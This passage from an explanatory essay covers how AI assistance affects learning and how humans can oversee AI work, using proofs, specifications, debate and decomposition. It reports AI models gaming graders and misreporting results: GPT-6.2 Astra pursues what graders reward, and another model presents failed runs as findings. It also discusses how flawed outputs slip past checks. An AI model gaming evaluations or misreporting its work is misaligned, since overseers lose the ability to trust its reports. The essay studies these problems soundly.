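A draft that aims for completeness protects against omissions, but it works only if the user deletes the items that don't belong, and these students left two-thirds of those items in place. A draft that aims for precision needs less deleting, but the user has to think of what is missing. The better choice for a novice therefore depends on whether a wrong item or a missing one would do more damage.

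### Whether use teaches the solution space

Novices might need the model's help only for a while, because they could learn the options by working through enough analyses with it. Choudhuri and colleagues found that 36.9% of the developers they surveyed described work they could not have done before AI, and some said they had learned new skills while doing it. People can easily mistake what they have produced for what they have learned, though, so a better test is how well they do without the model.

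Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 software developers, most with at least seven years' experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding errors, all of which a person needs to check such code.

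The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't reliably faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to running into errors and fixing them. Fixing errors would teach a developer how answers usually go wrong, which is the part of the solution space that a finished program doesn't show.

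Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The researchers sorted the AI users into six groups by pattern of use. In three groups, people asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people relied more on the assistant to write or repair the code, and averages ranged from 24% to 39%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, warns that some groups had only four or five members. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

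In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 computer science students write short programs, either with ChatGPT or with only web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% for their code and the search group 69%. When asked about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group recalled 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later, the figures were 39% and 52%. Neither group forgot much in between, so the difference arose while they were working. Some questions concerned details of the students' own solutions, which are harder to remember for someone who didn't write them.

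Similar losses appear outside programming. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had 585 people work on fractions, some with an assistant that already had the solutions. After the researchers removed the assistant, its users solved 71% of the remaining problems, while people who had worked without it solved 77%. Users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The two groups of users had done equally well on a test beforehand, so a difference in skill is a less likely explanation, but they may have differed in motivation.

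Randomised trials that changed the assistant's behaviour give firmer evidence on this point. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, in which ordinary access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version designed to guide students largely avoided this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the AI does the work and a person checks it.

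Unlike experiments that found a loss, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that people with less education still did modestly better after losing access to the assistant. It found no evidence that earlier use lowered average performance in either education group. But the follow-up came immediately and used the same task, so participants may have remembered the answer without learning a method.

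Little of this work concerns learning to check. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which talking to an AI system helped people judge whether claims were true. Over the course of the study, however, they became less accurate at judging new claims without the system. The study had no comparison group, so the decline may have occurred because the later claims were harder or the participants had grown tired of the task.

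The same paper proposes a stricter test of lasting learning, in which people judge new claims on topics they haven't practised, months later and without the assistant. One of its examples is a claim that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, when the only trial used trained athletes. Someone who has learned the rule, not just the answer, will withhold judgement. For the shop's owner, a comparable test might involve a free-delivery offer that the shop assigns randomly by postcode. An owner who has learned to count whatever the shop randomised should object to an analysis that counts customers instead of postcodes.

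## What this means for human oversight

Human oversight means arrangements by which people can notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. A manager who oversees a junior colleague could usually do the colleague's job. People who oversee AI systems often can't do the system's job. Many users ask for programs they could not write, and models have begun to prove theorems that had defeated every mathematician who tried. The argument that people can oversee such work anyway has three premises:

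1. Checking a piece of work is easier than producing it.
2. The overseer has a reliable test, which good work passes and bad work fails.
3. The overseer applies the test.

All three have to be true of the work in question, and some kinds of work meet them much better than others.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

NDTV's *AI Cracks 87-Year-Old Math Mystery That Had Stumped Mathematicians Since 1939* (2026) reports that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture eluded mathematicians for nearly 90 years but fits into 216 characters. So it was far easier to check than to find. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method can solve every problem in NP, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

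Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that most everyday work is easier to check than to do. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, and people can tell that a program is useful to them without being able to write it. If that is right, people could delegate a great deal to AI systems, including research on how to make AI safe, and keep control by checking the results.

Researcher John Wentworth argues that the idea that checking is easier than producing comes from NP problems and doesn't hold in general. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt. Producing is easier than checking in this case because the producer can choose a simple program, while the checker must handle any program.

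Christiano answers that a checker can send the work back. Someone who asks for a pile of sand six inches high, and gets one too close to six inches to tell whether it is tall enough, can ask for a taller one. Someone who asks for a program that halts can likewise reject any program too obscure to judge. Theory also supports Christiano's side. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato formalize the belief that discovering true statements about a program is harder than checking statements somebody else proposes. They also prove that both tasks are subject to a version of Rice's theorem, which limits what any program can determine about the behaviour of other programs, so checking can be easier than discovery and still be impossible in general.

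Sending work back is less effective when the system producing it is trying to get bad work accepted. Suppose a check lets through 1% of flawed answers. If a system generates 100 flawed answers and can predict which would pass, the chance that it has at least one to submit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This can happen without bad intentions, because training that rewards approval also rewards flaws that reviewers miss. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted.

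Wentworth also argues that people can't easily check every property they care about. A client who hires a contractor to write part of an app can see whether the app works but will struggle to tell whether it has security holes. Software can in principle prove that code is secure, but defining "secure" precisely enough may take as much work as writing the code. Similarly, a buyer can measure a chair in the shop but may need months of sitting in it to learn that it causes back pain.

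Others in the debate reply that cases like choosing a refrigerator are hard because no buyer has a formula for scoring refrigerators. With such a formula, the choice would take very little computation. This is Simon's ill-structured problem again, and it suggests that the two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Checking is usually easier when the overseer has a complete test, but it is harder to say how often overseers have one.

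### Four kinds of work

| Work | What a reviewer can test it against | Who applies the test |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The rules of logic, for every step | A computer |
| Program with tests | The cases that somebody thought to include | A computer |
| Medical plan | Guidelines, known drug interactions, the patient's history | A clinician, often short of time |
| Strategy report | Its own figures and sources, but no agreed standard for its advice | Managers, using their judgement |

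A formal proof, written so that a computer can check every step, meets all three premises, at least for the theorem as its author wrote it. A program with tests comes close, since a computer can rerun the tests many times without losing accuracy, and the results don't depend on trust in the author. But tests can miss defects, as they did with the billing program that ignored refunds.

A physician can check a medical plan for a dangerous dose or an allergy much faster than they can draw up the plan. It is harder to test whether the plan is the best one for this patient, and even the outcome provides little evidence. Suppose 80% of patients recover on the right treatment and 70% on the wrong one. If a physician thinks a plan is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the patient then recovers, the physician should be only 53% confident that the plan was right. Physicians also don't always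 use the knowledge they have. In the CORA experiment, they abandoned answers they had just got right.

Oversight is weakest for the strategy report. Suppose a model advises the shop's owner to open a second warehouse. The owner can read the report in half an hour and check its sums, but the advice depends on forecasts and on what the owner wants from the business. If the owner opens the warehouse and profits rise the next year, that may be because a competitor closed, and the owner can't see what would have happened without the warehouse.

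### A proof that a computer can check

A result from December 2026 shows how much a mechanical test can do. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which are rules that take each point of a space to a point in the same space. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator has a direction in which it only multiplies by a number, so the line in that direction is invariant. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar holds in infinitely many dimensions. The most important case was Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry.

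Experts had found this hard to get right. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every bounded operator on such a space has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace (one other than the zero point and the whole space). According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), other mathematicians found a gap in the proof within days, and the two withdrew the paper.

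On 14 November 2026 an internal research model at Anthropic proved the opposite by constructing an operator with no such subspace. It built the operator as the limit of simpler ones on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that an invariant subspace would lead to a contradiction. Anthropic released the proof on 2 December in a paper of only five pages, and its researchers read the paper and confirmed the argument. The company also released a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from earlier ones.

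Lean is itself a program, and it has had bugs. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one from the summer of 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why the risk is still small. A short piece of code called the kernel does the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. The kernel also follows fixed rules, whereas a language model works statistically, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake.

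*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent group rebuilt the proof from its source files and ran it through three such checkers, all of which accepted it. The group also tested one of the checkers by forbidding an axiom that the proof needs, and the checker correctly rejected the proof.

People can read five pages, but not the roughly 17 million lines of Lean that make up the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and announced the next day that it had full confidence in the proof. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a proof that none of them could have produced or will ever read in full.

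### Stating the right theorem

Lean can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one people meant. Matemáticas y sus fronteras notes that Anthropic's own files admit this. No machine confirms that the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and a separate document lists small differences between the two versions. A person has to compare them, and that takes knowledge of the subject. Leaving one condition out of the invariant subspace theorem would change it completely:

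| Condition left out | What the theorem would then be |
|---|---|
| The space has infinitely many dimensions | Trivial, because a one-dimensional space has nothing between the zero point and the whole |
| The space is a Hilbert space | Old, because Per Enflo and Charles Read found examples in the more general Banach spaces in the 1980s |
| The subspaces are closed, meaning that they contain all their limit points | False, because the points that an operator generates from one starting point always span a smaller invariant subspace |

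Lean would reject any attempted proof of the false version, but it would accept proofs of the trivial and old ones. Someone who didn't know the field could then announce a solution to a famous problem when Lean had verified a proof of a different statement. Go Check Yourself guarded against this by expanding every definition in the statement and confirming that it concerns closed subspaces of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. As a test, it also removed the word "closed", and the proof stopped working.

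According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 files (13%) that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers did not contain the theorem that the paper claimed, even though every file had passed a machine check.

When a computer checks a proof, nobody has to follow it, but an overseer still has to know what the theorem should state and which easier statements resemble it. Much of knowing a solution space is knowing conditions and common mistakes like these.

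### From theorems to software

Software developers can use the same method if they can describe what a program should do. This description, called a specification, serves as the theorem to be proved. Experts have written such proofs by hand for decades, but a single program could take them years.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes the method. Many of these libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it fails. Claude turned the tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls a library, would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug,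 it fixed the code and wrote a new proof.

One of the bugs was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzz tests could easily have missed it for years, because they can try only a tiny share of inputs that large. A proof covers every input its specification allows.

These proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. They guarantee only the properties in the specification, so a decoder that turned every photograph black could satisfy a specification that only forbids crashing. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, makes the general point that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it.

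Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that shows how much a good specification helps. The researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old code containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of a rule the program should obey. In some trials the model had to infer the rule from the code, and in others the researchers supplied it.

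| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |

The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so the hint also showed the model where to look. A programmer who states a rule before anyone knows of a bug would have to guess which of many rules matters, and would probably gain less. Models are also getting better at inferring rules. Without the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs by reviewing the code and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15, though the newer models had also memorized some of the older bugs during training.

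A computer can sometimes write the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that translates code from one proof language to another and derives the specification from the original code. The translation is correct if it does what the original did. This works well for rewriting and improving existing programs, though the translation will also reproduce any mistakes in the original. A program that does something new has no original, so a person still has to say what it should do.

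Even with all these tools, the shop's owner could get the wrong answer. Suppose a specification defines *z* by a formula that wrongly treats the 10,000 visits as independent. A computer could prove that the code calculates this *z* without error, but the result would still be 2.6 because the proof wouldn't correct the formula.

### Work without a mechanical test

Most office work has no specification that a computer could check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested models on some of its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that it could hand the task over. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

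If an employee had submitted the work for any of the tasks behind that score, it would have been sent back for revision or thrown out. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who had run such experiments would have first asked whether the limit was high enough, but one without that experience might have found the result interesting.

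The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that task.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met its standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. People who graded the work by hand therefore found a large difference that the benchmarks had missed. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, so they are least informative about the work that most needs an expert reviewer.

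Epoch wrote both the tasks and the standard, so another employer might rank the two models differently. That is a weakness if one wants to know which model is better overall, but it also shows that people judging open-ended work need to know what the employer, in this case Epoch, considers good.

### Attempts to replace the missing knowledge

Research on scalable oversight studies how people can supervise systems that have more knowledge than they do. Much of this work is meant to replace knowledge that the overseer lacks. To test a method, researchers need someone who can tell whether the overseer was right. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to arrange this, which became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers with the model's help but without consulting the experts, who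 then score the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) reports an early experiment in which participants chatted with an unreliable model while answering exam questions from many subjects and questions about stories too long to read in the time available. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people working alone. The result was encouraging, but the questions were multiple choice, so the right answer was always among the options participants saw.

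Debate, in which a judge hears arguments for opposite answers, rests on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Early results conflicted:

- Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people one round of arguments for each answer to hard reading questions, and the arguments didn't help.
- Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate over several rounds about a story the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.
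- Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% without any help.

In the two successful experiments, the judge mainly lacked access to a text, which the debaters could quote. A judge can understand a quotation without special training, but domain knowledge is harder to convey by quoting. If two debaters disagree about whether the shop's analysis should count visits or customers, both can quote the sales file accurately, and the judge still has to understand why the random assignment settles the question.

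Decomposition divides a task into parts small enough for the overseer to judge. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained an OpenAI model to summarise short sections of a book and then summarise those summaries. People could judge each step without reading the book. About 5% of the final summaries were as good as ones written by people. The method has trouble with details that matter only in combination with other parts, such as a detail in the first chapter that explains the last. The agent that deleted the shop's negative prices made this kind of error, because deleting them looks reasonable unless you also consider returns.

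More recent results are less encouraging. People in the 2026 complementarity study corrected fewer of a model's errors when a model helped them, and Shi and colleagues report details that suggest why. When Gemini divided questions about culture into smaller ones, it answered 96% of the smaller questions itself, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the person nothing to answer. The participants were mostly approving the model's work. They recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans for a household robot without help, but only 81.2% or 84.9% with help, depending on the method. Their accuracy on safe plans rose with help. This suggests a change in response bias, with people more willing to approve plans of every kind.

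Shi and colleagues conclude that assistance must make errors easier to detect, perhaps by producing evidence, tests or smaller claims that people can verify. A Lean proof does this for mathematics, but nobody has shown that it can be done for a strategy report. Sandwiching becomes harder to use as models improve, because once a model is better than every expert, nobody can score the result with confidence.

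### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires competent human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop the systems, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

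Under the text adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and from August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

The Act doesn't define how much domain knowledge counts as competence, so a job title might satisfy an inspector. Even real competence may not be enough, since the Greek teachers had the knowledge and authority to correct the suggested grades but left much of the error uncorrected.

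In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm, because people are often unable to do what the policies expect of them and the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system. Before an agency uses a system, Green would require it to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. An overseer who cannot do what a policy expects takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

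Airports test whether screeners notice weapons by sometimes inserting the image of one into a picture of real luggage and recording whether the screener reports it. A company could test its overseers the same way by planting known errors in the reports they review, as Litvak did with psychology papers. It would also have to count false alarms. The errors should be of the kind found in the overseer's own work, because a high score on accounting mistakes is no evidence that the same person would notice a faulty experiment.

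### Matching reviewers to the work

An agent's report may cover several subjects, and a reviewer can be an expert in one and a novice in another. Suppose the shop's report counts the wrong unit and also omits returns. A statistician has an 80% chance of noticing the wrong unit and a 20% chance of noticing the missing returns, and for a retail manager the chances are reversed. If reviewers work independently, two statisticians have a 35% chance of finding both errors between them, because the second mostly finds what the first has already found. A statistician and a retail manager have a 71% chance.

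Organisers of scientific conferences face this problem on a large scale and use software to compare each submission with the reviewers' own papers. In *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked researchers how well they could have reviewed papers they had recently read, then tested whether several programs could predict the answers. When choosing which of two papers a researcher could review better, the programs were wrong in 12–30% of easy cases and 36–43% of hard ones, while guessing would be wrong half the time. Similar vocabulary is evidently an imperfect sign that a person can judge a paper, and companies that assign reviewers by department have even less information.

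### Where future reviewers will come from

Today's expert reviewers mostly learned by doing the work that AI systems now do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge described the same situation in automated factories. The operators who monitored the machines had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

Surgery is a more recent case. In a traditional operation, trainees get practice because the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands. Beane (2019), in *Shadow Learning*, found that a surgeon with a robot can control all the instruments alone, and that many trainees mostly watched. Established experts can lose skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of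 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes over those months may explain part of the drop.

The experiments on skill formation found a similar effect in beginners, who learned less when they let an assistant do the work. Mathematicians have begun to worry about this too. El Colombiano's *Resuelve las matemáticas, resuelve todo* reports on a letter in which 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warn that mass-produced answers could destroy the conditions that give rise to new ideas. It also describes how Sidharth Hariharan, a graduate student, helped lead a team of six that spent more than two years translating a famous proof into a form a computer could check. An AI system used the team's plan to finish the job in five days. The code still needed months of human work to be useful, and people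 who had spent two years on the proof were well prepared to do it.

A shortage of experts would appear slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior members, 40 of whom retire each year, and juniors take ten years to become senior. If only 20 juniors a year reach senior level, 800 seniors remain after ten years. If the profession then fixes its training, the first additional seniors arrive ten years later, when 600 remain. Employers also have little reason to act early, because training a junior costs money now and the junior may later work for somebody else.

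Some mathematicians expect people to learn from what the machines produce. According to OKdiario's *Los matemáticos avisan*, Timothy Gowers imagines an archive of nearly forgotten results that nobody knows how to use, while Daniel Litt thinks a library of proofs and guides would raise new questions for people to work on. The invariant subspace counterexample gives Litt some support, because the mathematician Cătălin Badea published an explanation of the construction for human readers within days of its release. But Badea already knew the field well enough to explain the construction, and students who read the explanation will still need practice before they can judge the next construction.
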